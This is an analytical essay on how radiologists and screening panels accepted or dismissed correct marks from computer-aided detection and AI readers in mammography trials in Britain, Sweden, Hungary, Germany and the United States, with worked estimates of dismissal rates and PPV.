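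*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers. Of the 227 cancers found by either procedure, 170 were found by both, 29 only by double reading, and 28 only by one reader with CAD. Double reading therefore found 199 and one reader with CAD found 198. The published sensitivity of double reading, 87.7%, is 199 divided by 227, so it does not count cancers that both procedures missed.

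Gilbert's team then reviewed the 29 cancers that the CAD reader had missed. CAD had correctly marked 68% of them, about 20, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography CAD recalls baffle CADET II researchers*, a report from a 2009 congress. Gilbert said that the single readers had ignored 12% of the cases with correct prompts. She found no obvious difference in mammographic features, size or visibility between the cancers that only the double readers recalled and those that only the CAD reader recalled.

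A separate AuntMinnie report gives somewhat different numbers. It has 201 cancers with known prompt data, 160 recalled by the CAD reader and 16 ignored despite a correct mark. The 160 must be the correctly marked cancers that readers recalled, because 160 and 16 make 176, and that total matches the breakdown by type of lesion:

| Type of lesion | Correctly marked cancers | Dismissed | Dismissal rate |
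|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 117 | 6 | 5% |
| Microcalcifications | 48 | 5 | 10% |
| Parenchymal distortion | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Asymmetric density (by subtraction) | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| All | 176 | 16 | 9% |

A parenchymal distortion, or deformity, is a disturbance in the pattern of the breast tissue without a distinct lump. *Mammographic features of breast cancers at single reading with computer-aided detection* (2010), a review led by Jonathan James of the Nottingham Breast Institute, reports that double reading recalled more cancers that appeared as parenchymal deformities, while single reading with CAD recalled more that appeared as asymmetric densities. The difference by lesion type was statistically significant, but size had no effect. The numbers are small. According to AuntMinnie's *Double readers top CAD in finding breast tissue deformities*, the double readers alone caught seven of the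 14 deformities, and the CAD reader alone caught one.

CAD marked only half of the deformities, which partly explains why the reader using it missed some of them. Calcifications are often thought of as CAD's strong point, and it marked every cancer that appeared as microcalcifications. The reader still dismissed the marks on six of these cancers, which the double readers recalled.

As the previous section noted, readers dismissed 12 of 31 subtle cancers. If all 31 had correct marks, readers dismissed 39% of the subtle cancers and 3% of the others (4 of 145).

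The 9% dismissal rate covers all correct marks, including many on cancers the reader had already noticed. The trial allows only a crude estimate for overlooked cancers. AuntMinnie's congress report gives a figure of 84% correctly marked, which makes sense only if it refers to the 28 cancers that the CAD reader alone recalled. In that case, the reader would have accepted about 24 correct marks and dismissed about 20 among the 29 cancers they missed, a dismissal rate of about 45%. The true rate was higher if the reader had spotted some of the 24 unaided, and lower if marks also helped with some of the 170 cancers that everyone caught.

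Both rates leave out cancers that the double readers also missed. At England's current rate, a group of 28,204 women would have about 85 interval cancers, 17 of them with some visible sign on the earlier mammogram. If CAD had marked all 17 and the CAD reader had dismissed all the marks, the overall rate would rise from 9% to 17%. Including cancers found at the next screen would raise it further.

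The 27 readers included 17 radiologists, two breast clinicians and eight technologists, according to *Cardiovascular Business*. In a companion analysis, Matthew Wallis of Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge found that the least experienced readers had their highest detection rates with CAD, but also more recalls. The gain over double reading was not statistically significant, but it fits the hint from Chicago that less experienced readers ignore fewer correct marks.

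### What the large American comparisons measured

By the time the CADET II results came out, American radiologists had widely adopted CAD, partly because insurers paid for it. Masud and colleagues put the extra payment at about $7 an image from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, and more than $20 from private insurers. Medicare spent $33.7 million on CAD for breast screening in 2008. In a survey of 257 radiologists, 74% thought double reading improved cancer detection and only 55% thought CAD did, yet most used CAD and not double reading.

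In 2007, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues published a comparison covering 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during that time. At those seven, recalls rose from 10.1% of screens to 13.2% and biopsies rose by a fifth, while the number of cancers detected hardly changed. Many radiologists found the comparison hard to accept. MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy* reported that Ferris Hall, in an editorial, called it the most comprehensive analysis of CAD in breast screening to date and its results surprising and disappointing.

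*Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (Fenton, Abraham and colleagues, 2011), a larger study, analysed over 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women. According to NEJM Clinician, 25 of the 90 centres had used CAD, for an average of 27.5 months, and 1,013 of the 7,722 women with cancer had been screened with it. Recalls rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, much less than in the earlier study.

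In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues studied digital mammograms. According to NEJM Clinician, the study included about 324,000 women and 271 radiologists, with 495,000 screens read with CAD and 130,000 without it between 2003 and 2009. By then, CAD was used for more than 90% of American mammograms.

| Comparison | Women | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton, 2007 (before and after CAD) | 222,135 | 80.4% to 84.0%, not significant | 90.2% to 87.2% | 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 screens |
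| Fenton and colleagues, 2011 (before and after CAD) | 684,956 | unchanged | 91.9% to 91.4% | no improvement |
| Lehman, 2015 (with and without CAD) | about 324,000 | 85% to 87% in both groups | 91% to 92% in both groups | about 4 per 1,000 screens overall |

Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist does not recall. (The Lehman detection figure is calculated from the 3,159 cancers and the sensitivity.) One large American comparison did favor CAD. *Breast screening trial favors computer-aided detection* (Diagnostic Imaging, 2008) reports that Matthew Gromet's evaluation of nearly a quarter of a million mammograms in Charlotte, North Carolina, found CAD more sensitive than double reading, with fewer recalls.

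These studies provide much information about what happened when clinics bought CAD, but very little about whether radiologists dismissed correct marks. Fenton's first comparison classified each facility, month by month, as using CAD or not. The records included the radiologist's assessment and any later cancer, but not what the software had marked or how the radiologist had responded. With CAD in use, radiologists missed about 25 of 156 cancers, but the data can't show whether the software had marked none of the 25, some of them or all of them.

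The rise in recalls shows that radiologists accepted some of the marks, enough to recall about 31 more women per 1,000 at the seven facilities in the 2007 study.

### Why did CAD disappoint?

In 2011, Nishikawa criticized before-and-after comparisons of CAD, arguing that most CAD studies were looking for the wrong thing. In a hypothetical screening program, 100 new cancers arise each year, radiologists miss 20 of them, and the next annual screen always catches those 20. Introducing CAD then cuts the yearly misses from 20 to 10.

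| Year | New cancers found | Last year's misses found | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before CAD | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| First year with CAD | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Every later year | 90 | 10 | 100 |

In general, with N new cancers a year and a share m missed, the number found in year t is

found(t) = N × (1 − m(t)) + N × m(t − 1)

When m stops changing, the two terms in m cancel, and the total number of cancers found is N regardless of how well the readers perform. CAD therefore raises the number found for only one year. After that, radiologists find the same number of cancers as before, each a little earlier. Nishikawa concluded that researchers should look for smaller and earlier-stage cancers, and he dismissed two meta-analyses of CAD because they had pooled before-and-after studies with sequential ones.

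The algebra is right, but it does not explain all of the evidence against CAD. Some missed cancers become interval cancers before the next screen, and a tool that prevented many of those should raise sensitivity, which did not change in the 2011 study. Yeager reported that the study also found no improvement in the stage, size or lymph-node status of invasive cancers, the outcomes Nishikawa preferred. Masud and colleagues reviewed two analyses of Medicare patients with different results. One linked CAD to earlier stages of invasive cancer, and the other found no clinically significant change in stage.

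His point about sample size holds up better. He said that if CAD can help only the fewer than one in 1,000 women whose cancer the radiologist overlooks, a study of it has to be at least five times the size of other screening studies. Even Lehman's study was small by that standard. In the Chicago experiment, CAD helped radiologists find about 12% of the cancers they had overlooked. The same effect in Lehman's data would raise sensitivity by less than 2 percentage points, while chance alone could shift the difference between her two groups by about 3 points either way.

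Barring some hidden difference between the groups, the large comparisons rule out the 77% cut in missed cancers promised in 2000. A cut that large would have raised sensitivity from about 86% to about 97%, and no such increase appeared.

CAD marked most of the cancers that people find (40 of 49 in Plano and 176 of 201 in CADET II), but a much smaller share of those they overlook (about 13 of 31 in Chicago). Someone who blames the software rather than the readers can point to that gap, to the half of the parenchymal deformities that CAD failed to mark, and to the 25 Spanish recalls that found no cancer.

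CADET II is the strongest evidence on the other side. The software had marked most of the cancers that the single reader using CAD missed. Had that reader acted on every correct mark, they would have found 214 to 218 of the 227 cancers (94% to 96%), compared with 199 for two readers. The trial cannot show whether readers could have picked out those marks from the false ones around them without recalling many more healthy women.

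Nishikawa thought the problem was largely how radiologists used the software. In 2012 he proposed that every facility audit its false-negative mammograms each year, and he was almost certain that radiologists would find cancers that CAD had marked and they had passed over. Such an audit would have counted these cancers, which the large comparisons did not do. It would also have given radiologists a one-sided picture, because a review of missed cancers includes the correct marks they rejected but none of the thousands of false marks they rightly rejected.

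## What do consensus panels do when only the AI flags a mammogram?

Hardly anyone recorded which CAD marks radiologists rejected. Rejected flags from an AI reader are recorded almost automatically, because each flag sends the mammogram to a panel that must enter a decision. Several live programmes have therefore reported exactly how many AI flags their panels rejected, but most of the follow-up needed to show which of those women had cancer is still missing.

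### Three readers in Stockholm

The most detailed record comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm that ran from April 2021 to June 2022. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) reported its main results in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Two radiologists and an AI system, Insight MMG from the South Korean company Lunit, read every mammogram without access to one another's results. If any of the three flagged it as abnormal, two radiologists discussed the images and decided whether to recall the woman.

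For every case, including those the AI had not flagged, the panel could see the AI's score for the whole examination, an outline around each suspicious area and a score for each outline. According to the researchers, the panel also knew when two colleagues had already looked at the images and found nothing. One of those colleagues was probably on the panel in some cases, because the hospital had 11 breast radiologists and staffed its panels with whoever was available. If it had chosen panel members at random, about a third of the panels judging an AI-only flag would have included someone who had already called that mammogram normal.

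*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the panel's decisions by who had flagged the mammogram. The panel reviewed mammograms from 5,489 of the 54,991 women and recalled 1,348 women. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Recall share | Cancers | PPV | Cancers per 1,000 flagged |
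|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 | 14.2% | 9 | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 | 4.6% | 19 | 22% | 10 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 | 57.2% | 9 | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 | 38.6% | 61 | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 484 | 400 | 82.6% | 137 | 34% | 283 |

(The five recall counts add up to 1,353, so there is a small slip somewhere. The 2023 paper also covered 590 more women, 34 of them with cancer. Radiologists had flagged most of the 590, so they were probably women who had reported a lump. The AI-only row is almost the same in both papers.)

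The panel dismissed 1,800 of the 1,886 AI-only flags (95%), compared with 86% of the flags that came from one radiologist alone. In both groups, one reader had voted for recall and two against, but the panel recalled about three times as large a share when the reader voting for recall was a radiologist.

The panel also preferred colleagues when two readers had flagged the case. It recalled 57% of the women flagged by two radiologists and 39% of those flagged by the AI and one radiologist, although cancers were nearly seven times as common in the second group. In a statement from Capio Sankt Göran Hospital, *10 gånger fler cancerfall hittas när AI har flaggat en mammografiundersökning*, Karin Dembrower explained that radiologists tend to agree with one another and see the same things. The table fits that explanation. There were 5 cancers per 1,000 flags when one radiologist flagged the case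 alone, 14 when a second radiologist also flagged it, and 97 when the AI did.

The panel also discounted the AI's normal results. It recalled 623 women whose mammograms one or both radiologists had flagged but the AI had not, and found 18 cancers, or about one for every 35 women recalled.

### A strict filter raises PPV by itself

It is tempting to go straight from 22% against 3.4% to the conclusion that the panel should have recalled more of the AI-only cases. Dembrower's team suspected as much, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, which reported that the panel may have recalled too few of these women. But any panel that recalls only the most suspicious few will have a high PPV, whoever flagged them. A simple identity separates the two effects:

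PPV = (cancers found ÷ flags) ÷ (recalls ÷ flags)

The positive predictive value (PPV) of recall is the percentage of flags that led to a cancer diagnosis divided by the percentage that led to recall. It was 22% for AI-only flags (1.01% ÷ 4.56%) and 3.4% for flags from one radiologist (0.48% ÷ 14.2%). The PPV was 6.5 times as high for AI-only flags because the panel's recall rate was 3.1 times lower and it found 2.1 times as many cancers per flag. If the panel had recalled AI-only cases at the same rate as the radiologists' cases, it would have recalled 267 women instead of 86. Even if the extra 181 recalls had found no cancer, the PPV would have been 7%, still twice that of the radiologists' flags.

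So strictness explains most of the gap, but not all of it. The remaining factor of 2.1 is based on 19 cancers against 9. If the two kinds of flag were equally likely to indicate cancer, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. However, the count of 19 is probably less complete, because the panel sent home a larger share of the AI-only women and so had more chances to miss cancers among them.

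These results don't show whether the panel was too strict, because that depends on how many of the women it nearly recalled had cancer. The 86 women it recalled could have been 25 with an obvious abnormality, 19 of whom had cancer, and 61 marginal cases, none with cancer. The average PPV would then be 22%, but recalling more marginal cases would still be a bad idea.

The panel's decisions on its colleagues' flags give a rough standard for judging its decisions on AI-only flags. It recalled women flagged by colleagues at an average PPV of 3.4%, so some of them must have had a lower chance of cancer than that. To be consistent, it should have recalled AI-only cases down to about the same chance. It recalled too few of these cases if the 1,800 women it sent home included a sizeable group with a chance above about 3%.

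### Mistrust, or signs that are hard to see?

The researchers suggested an explanation other than mistrust, telling AuntMinnie that the AI-flagged mammograms might contain image signs that are "less obvious for a radiologist". Two radiologists had already passed each of these mammograms, so some of the AI-only flags must have marked very faint signs, and others must have marked nothing.

In the 2023 figures, 11 of the 19 cancers that only the AI flagged were invasive (58%), compared with 195 of the 250 that at least one radiologist had flagged (78%). The rest were presumably in situ, meaning still confined to the milk ducts. But five of the 19 were invasive cancers that were larger than 2 cm or had reached the lymph nodes. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reported that the AI-only PPV was also higher for invasive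 cancers alone, at 13% against 3.07% for one radiologist.

The AI had outlined the right place in all 19. This is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems, because a panel is unlikely to recall a woman for an outline around normal tissue. The 1,800 dismissed flags surely included many such outlines.

In 2023 the researchers had favoured a different explanation. They thought the panel was "nudged towards a negative decision" by knowing that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious, so the trial probably underestimated the AI. If so, the panel was treating two human opinions as strong evidence rather than showing bias against software, and might have been just as hard on a third radiologist who disagreed with the first two.

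The trial cannot separate these explanations, because the panel always knew where a flag came from. In Sossavi's French experiment, second readers dismissed the AI's correct marks about as often when the source was hidden as when they knew it, which favours the idea that AI-only signs are harder to accept on their merits. But the French readers did not know that two colleagues had called the mammogram normal, and this may be the stronger influence.

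### The 1,800 women the panel sent home

In the 2023 paper, the researchers announced a 23-month follow-up and a later study of interval cancers that a radiologist or the AI had flagged but the panel had dismissed. The last woman joined in June 2022, so her follow-up ended in May 2024. In March 2025 the researchers still described the analysis as future work, according to AuntMinnie, and the radiologist Lars Grimm wrote in an editorial that longer follow-up would give a more complete picture. No results seem to have appeared since.

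*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* allows a crude estimate of how many interval cancers the AI would have flagged in Stockholm. That collection included 1,812 interval cancers, about 1.8 per 1,000 examinations. The AI flagged 19.0% of them when set to flag 3% of all examinations, and 38.2% when set to flag 10%. The Stockholm system flagged 5.5% of examinations, between those two settings. At the same rate of interval cancers, the 54,991 Stockholm women would have had about 98, and the AI would have flagged between 19 and 37 of them.

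Some of those flags would have been in the wrong place. In Kelly's English data on Google's system, 58% of the flags on interval cancers marked the exact lesion. At that rate, the panel would have dismissed correct flags for 11 to 22 women with cancer. It accepted 19, so its dismissal rate was roughly 37% to 54%. The true rate could be lower, because a radiologist had probably flagged some of these women as well, or higher, because the estimate leaves out cancers found at the next screening round. The estimate's two main percentages also come from other AI systems in other countries.

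These numbers are weak evidence that the panel was too strict. Suppose that half of the 11 to 22 cancers were among the 181 extra women whom the panel would have recalled if it had treated the AI like a colleague. Then between 3% and 6% of those recalls would have found cancer, about the same as or slightly better than the 3.4% that the panel accepted from one radiologist. The panel's inconsistency would be modest, far smaller than the contrast between 22% and 3.4% suggests.

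### The AI as an extra reader in Hungary

Some programmes keep both human readers and use the AI only to double-check the mammograms they judge normal. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) evaluated this arrangement at four sites of MaMMa Klinika, a Hungarian screening provider. Ng works for Kheiron Medical Technologies, the London company that made the AI system, Mia. Two radiologists read each mammogram without the AI. If they decided against recall but the AI flagged the mammogram, another radiologist reviewed it with the regions the AI had marked as suspicious outlined.

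These cases are not all strictly AI-only flags, because one of the two radiologists may have wanted to recall the woman before the ordinary arbitrator decided against it.

In the first pilot, a single senior radiologist reviewed 396 cases that only the AI had flagged and recalled six women, all of whom had cancer. An extended pilot covered the same site and period, plus three more sites. Three arbitrators read each of the 1,024 flagged cases, recalled 22 women and found 13 cancers. The clinic then set the AI to flag fewer mammograms and made the extra review part of its standard service, with one arbitrator deciding each case. In this live phase, up to January 2023, the arbitrators reviewed 1,186 cases, recalled 48 women and found 11 cancers.

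PPV fell from 100% to 59% to 23% as the share of flags leading to recall rose from 1.5% to 2.1% to 4.0%. PPV doesn't measure how well a panel judges AI flags, because a reviewer who never recalls a healthy woman, like the first radiologist, almost certainly sends some women with cancer home.

The timing of the letters may explain part of the change. During the pilots, the clinic had already given the women their double-reading result, so a recall meant reversing a normal result, and arbitrators would reasonably want stronger evidence for that. In live use, women heard nothing until the extra review was finished.

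Ng's team also simulated a higher threshold for the AI, which would have reduced the number of flags in live use from 1,186 to 457. The arbitrators had recalled 24 of those 457 women and found ten cancers, and had recalled 24 of the other 729 and found one. The overall PPV of 23% therefore combines 42% among the higher-scoring flags with 4% among the lower-scoring ones. If anything, the arbitrators in this study were too ready to accept the lower-scoring flags.

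Follow-up lasted two to nine months, too short to reveal many interval cancers among the women the arbitrators did not recall.

### Why a Scottish panel turned down 1,290 flags

GEMINI, an evaluation at NHS Grampian in Aberdeen, used a newer version of Mia in much the same way. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) covers 10,889 women screened between February and October 2023. After double reading ended without a recall, a group of two or three senior readers reviewed the AI's opinion on 1,345 of the women. They recalled 55 (4.1%), of whom 11 had cancer.

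The study team recorded why the readers turned down the other 1,290. In 53.6% of those cases, comparison with earlier mammograms showed no notable change. In 30.2%, the marked area had benign features, and in 7.0% it contained calcium in a blood vessel. Surgical scars accounted for 2.6%. In 2.4% the readers saw no lesion at all, and in 1.6% earlier tests of the same area had found no cancer.

More than half of the dismissals relied on images that the AI had not considered. An area that has looked the same for years is much less worrying than a new one, and the panel could check this quickly. A lack of change is good evidence that most of these dismissals were reasonable, but it doesn't rule out cancer in any one woman, since a slow-growing cancer may change little between screens.

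The panel's instructions also make stubbornness an unlikely explanation. Readers were supposed to recall women with subtle changes that might point to cancer, as well as those with visible suspicious findings. That is a lower threshold than one would expect from a panel trying to keep its recall rate low.

A team member timed each review with a stopwatch. The panel took 30 seconds or less in 848 cases (63%) and recalled seven of the women. Ordinary first and second readings at the centre average 30 to 60 seconds, and ordinary arbitration 60 to 120. The researchers concluded that senior readers could assess the AI's opinion critically and override it quickly. The short times might instead mean that the readers hardly looked, but three of the seven recalled women had cancer, so the panel could at least recognise a cancer in that time.

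The panel's longer reviews suggest that it could have recalled a few more women at a similar yield. It spent more than a minute on 130 cases, recalled 24 of the women and found four cancers. That is a PPV of 17%, compared with 20% for the whole set and 21.9% for routine screening at the centre. If the panel had already been recalling women down to the point where a recall was barely worthwhile, its hardest decisions should have produced few cancers. But four cancers are very few, and a review may take a long time because the breast is complicated, not because the decision is close.

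Four of the 11 cancers had already been through ordinary arbitration. A human reader had flagged each of these women's mammograms, but an arbitrator had decided against recall. Although panels often overrule the AI, its flag led a second group to reverse the decision in all four cases.

The three-year count of interval cancers was not available when the paper came out. The last three-year period ended in October 2026, so the centre should soon be able to compare the 1,290 dismissed flags with later diagnoses.

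### Warnings to the reader in Germany

The German screening programme tried a different arrangement, in which the AI prompts a radiologist directly to reconsider a reading. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use an AI-supported viewer from the Berlin company Vara. At least one radiologist used it for 260,739 of the women.

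The viewer's "safety net" applies to mammograms that the AI rates highly suspicious. The radiologist first reads the mammogram without help. If they judge it unsuspicious, an alert marks the suspicious area, and they must accept or reject the suggestion. Accepting it leads to a consensus conference.

The AI rated 3,959 mammograms highly suspicious, and an alert appeared for 2,233 of them. Radiologists had presumably already called most of the others suspicious. They accepted 1,077 alerts and rejected 1,156 (52%). The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

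| Programme | AI flags reviewed | Recalled | Cancers | Recall share | PPV | Cancers per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, AI-only flags | 1,886 | 86 | 19 | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Hungary, extended pilot | 1,024 | 22 | 13 | 2.1% | 59% | 13 |
| Hungary, live use | 1,186 | 48 | 11 | 4.0% | 23% | 9 |
| Scotland | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 4.1% | 20% | 8 |
| Germany, alerts shown | 2,233 | 541 | 204 | 24% | 38% | 91 |

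The German figures differ greatly from the rest, partly because the safety net's alerts were on more suspicious images. It flagged 1.5% of mammograms, while the Stockholm system flagged 5.5%. The German alerts were also not AI-only flags, because each went to one radiologist about their own reading, and the other radiologist may have flagged the same woman independently. Some of the 204 women would have gone to the consensus conference anyway.

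The makeup of the consensus conference may matter too. In Germany it includes both original readers and a head radiologist, so a radiologist who had accepted an alert could argue for it. In Stockholm, nobody on the panel had considered an AI-only case suspicious before the discussion began. The German radiologists also spent more time on safety-net cases than the Scottish panel usually did. Their median was 99 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal. However, they had chosen to use the software, so they may have been more receptive to it than most radiologists.

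Consensus panels did not always defer to the AI. In the AI group, 8,032 mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal still went to a consensus conference. The conferences recalled 1,905 of those women and found 20 cancers, about one in every 95 recalls.

The other four rows are similar. Across three countries and two AI systems, the panels recalled 2% to 5% of the women and found 8 to 13 cancers per 1,000 flags. Screening, by comparison, found about 11 cancers per 1,000 women in the whole Scottish group. After two human readers have passed a mammogram, cancer is so unlikely that an AI flag only raises the chance of finding one back to roughly what it is for any woman attending screening. A panel reviewing these flags will dismiss nearly all of them, and nearly all of its dismissals will be correct, whether or not it also dismisses some cancers.

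### Interval cancers in the MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial has the follow-up that these programmes lack, but it used AI differently. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to double reading without AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped the readers with detection, according to Contemporary OB/GYN (2026).

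A top score therefore gave a woman a second human reading and did not count as a vote for recall. If a radiologist rejected a correct mark, that happened during the ordinary reading, so there was no AI-only flag for a panel to rule on. The same is true of South Korea's AI-STREAM study, in which one radiologist reads with AI.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reports the interval-cancer results. Screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. That leaves 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group.

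HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* reported that the interval cancer rate with AI-supported screening was 0.88 times the rate with double reading (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. Headlines about a 12% cut go too far, because the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. AI-supported screening also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but if AI made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in seven.

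Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These are good results for AI-supported screening, but they don't show how often radiologists dismissed correct marks.

As with the large American comparisons of CAD, the total does not show how many of the 82 interval cancers the software had marked. Interval cancers could even fall while dismissals rose, if the AI marked many more cancers and radiologists accepted only some of the extra marks.

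Counting interval cancers also misses some of the dismissals. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening than the control group but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screen, or never. Likewise, when a radiologist rejects a correct mark, the cancer can go unnoticed until the next screen and then count as screen-detected. Warren and colleagues had both the AI's marks and follow-up through the next round when they studied how English panels handled the AI's correct recalls.

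## What happened to the AI's correct recalls in the NHS arbitration study?

Warren and colleagues started with 50,000 women, 25,000 from each of two London screening centres, most of whom had attended in 2016. They excluded women whose mammograms the AI could not process and 44 women with unclear records, which left 45,602. They then counted cancers over the 39 months after each screen.

The NHS arbitration study compared two ways of reading the same mammograms. The human arm used the recorded opinions of the two original readers. The AI arm kept the first reader's opinion and replaced the second reader with Google's system. Women were then sent to arbitration under each centre's usual rule. There were 3,449 arbitrations in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm, or 8,732 in all.

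Twenty-two accredited readers (18 radiologists and 4 consultant radiographers) arbitrated in changing pairs, outside working hours but on their usual workstations. They had 13.5 years of experience on average, but only one had used AI before. To prepare, they watched a ten-minute video and reviewed 100 practice cases that showed the AI's decision next to the true outcome. Each pair scored both breasts for suspicion from 1 to 5, with 3 or more meaning recall, and drew a box around anything they wanted to recall.

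The pairs also re-arbitrated the human arm, although the original decisions were on file. This was sensible because any effect of reading in an experiment should then apply to both arms.

### How the lead disappeared

Before arbitration, a woman counts as recalled if either reader in her arm flagged her for recall. Afterwards, she counts only if the panel agreed to recall her, or if both readers had flagged her and the centre's rule let her skip the panel. The "lost" columns below, calculated from the published percentages, give the share of recalled cancers that arbitration removed.

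| When the cancer was found | Women | Human arm, before and after | Lost | AI arm, before and after | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the screen | 352 | 100% to 92.6% | 7% | 99.1% to 92.3% | 7% |
| Between screens | 136 | 15.4% to 5.9% | 62% | 32.4% to 8.8% | 73% |
| At the next round | 235 | 12.8% to 5.5% | 57% | 34.0% to 8.1% | 76% |
| All | 723 | 55.7% to 48.0% | 14% | 65.4% to 49.2% | 25% |

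An AI could bring forward the diagnosis of interval and next-round cancers ("later cancers" below). Before arbitration, the AI arm had recalled 124 women with later cancers and the human arm had recalled 51. After arbitration, 31 of these recalls remained in the AI arm and 21 in the human arm, so the AI arm's lead fell from 73 women to 10.

The lead disappeared at both centres, despite their different arbitration rules. Over all 723 cancers, the AI arm was 1.2 percentage points ahead (confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2). This met the study's main criterion, that the AI arm be no more than 5 points worse than the human arm. The researchers concluded that replacing the second reader with AI did not lead to earlier detection.

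The panels also rejected many of the early suspicions raised by human readers. In the human arm, they rejected recall for 30 of the 51 later cancers that a reader had wanted to recall (59%), compared with 93 of 124 in the AI arm (75%). These numbers are small, so the gap between the arms could be partly due to chance. A large part of the rejection of the AI's recalls therefore reflects how arbitration treats any suspicion about a cancer that is still faint.

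The screen-detected cancers give a rough idea of how unreliable a panel's decision is. Clinicians had recalled and diagnosed all of these women at the time, but the panels in the experiment decided not to recall 26 of the 352 in the human arm and 24 in the AI arm.

### The 93 overruled recalls

The panel decided not to recall 93 women with cancer whom the AI had correctly recalled, and this is the study's most often quoted figure. Of these women, 13 had screen-detected cancers, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had next-round cancers. By coincidence, the number of later cancers lost in the AI arm was also 93, but that group includes some women whom only the first reader had recalled.

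The published percentages imply that the AI had recalled 332 women with screen-detected cancers, 37 with interval cancers and 68 with next-round cancers. Panels therefore overruled 4% of its recalls for screen-detected cancers, 76% of those for interval cancers and 76% of those for next-round cancers. They also overruled 74% of its recalls of women who stayed free of cancer, so they were no more likely to uphold a recall when the woman was later diagnosed with cancer.

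The panels' decisions look less damning once the locations of the AI's boxes are considered. Expert readers who took no part in the arbitration had drawn the true location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. After the main analysis, the researchers compared the AI's boxes with those locations.

| Where the AI's boxes were | Women |
|---|---|
| On the cancer, with no other boxes | 24 |
| On the cancer, with other boxes elsewhere | 20 |
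| On one of several cancers, but not on another | 4 |
| Not on the cancer | 36 |
| True location unknown | 9 |

Of these women, 48 had a correct prompt (24 + 20 + 4), or 57% of the 84 with a known location. The total could be as high as 57 women if the nine with an unknown location also had correct prompts.

In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, on Google's research site, Xi and Golden (2026) write that panels "mistakenly overruled" the AI on 93 cancers. Sending those women home was a mistake, but in 36 of the cases the AI had drawn a box around tissue with no cancer in it, and the panel was right to dismiss the box. The AI probably flagged many of those 36 women by chance. It drew boxes for 7% of cancer-free women, and at that rate it would have flagged about 26 of the 371 women with later cancers whatever their mammograms showed. The panels would have overruled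 about 19 of those 26.

The AI marked 16% of the interval cancers and 15% of the next-round cancers, about 57 in total. Of the 48 women whose AI recalls the panels overruled, at most 13 had screen-detected cancers, so at least 35 had later ones. The panels therefore dismissed at least about 60% of the AI's correct marks on later cancers, and possibly as many as 84%. The Chicago and Tuscan estimates for older CAD fall in the same range.

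Even some of the 48 may count as correct prompts only in a technical sense. For a cancer found later, the experts drew a box on the old mammogram where the cancer would appear, which they could do even if the old image showed nothing. This is often the case. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* that radiologists reviewing 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme found no visible sign of cancer on 82 of the screening mammograms (69%). If the AI marked such a place, by chance or otherwise, the panel had no visible reason to recall the woman.

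The experts also graded each cancer's visibility as very subtle, subtle or obvious. Sorting the 48 by that grade would largely separate the marks that panels should have accepted from those that no panel could have been expected to accept.

### What the clues to the cause are worth

Warren and colleagues tentatively suggest several reasons why the panels overruled the AI's correct recalls. One is that extra boxes distracted the panels. The AI drew an average of 1.27 false boxes per woman in the 93 overruled cases, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer.

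This comparison exaggerates the difference. The 0.52 is an average over all 723 women with cancer, including 286 for whom the AI drew no boxes. Among the other 437, the average was about 0.86. The overruled group also includes the 36 women whose boxes all missed the cancer, who each have at least one false box by definition, so part of the remaining gap comes from how the group was chosen.

In 24 of the 48 cases where panels dismissed a correct mark and sent the woman home, the AI had drawn a box on the cancer and no others. Surplus boxes therefore can't explain at least half of the dismissals.

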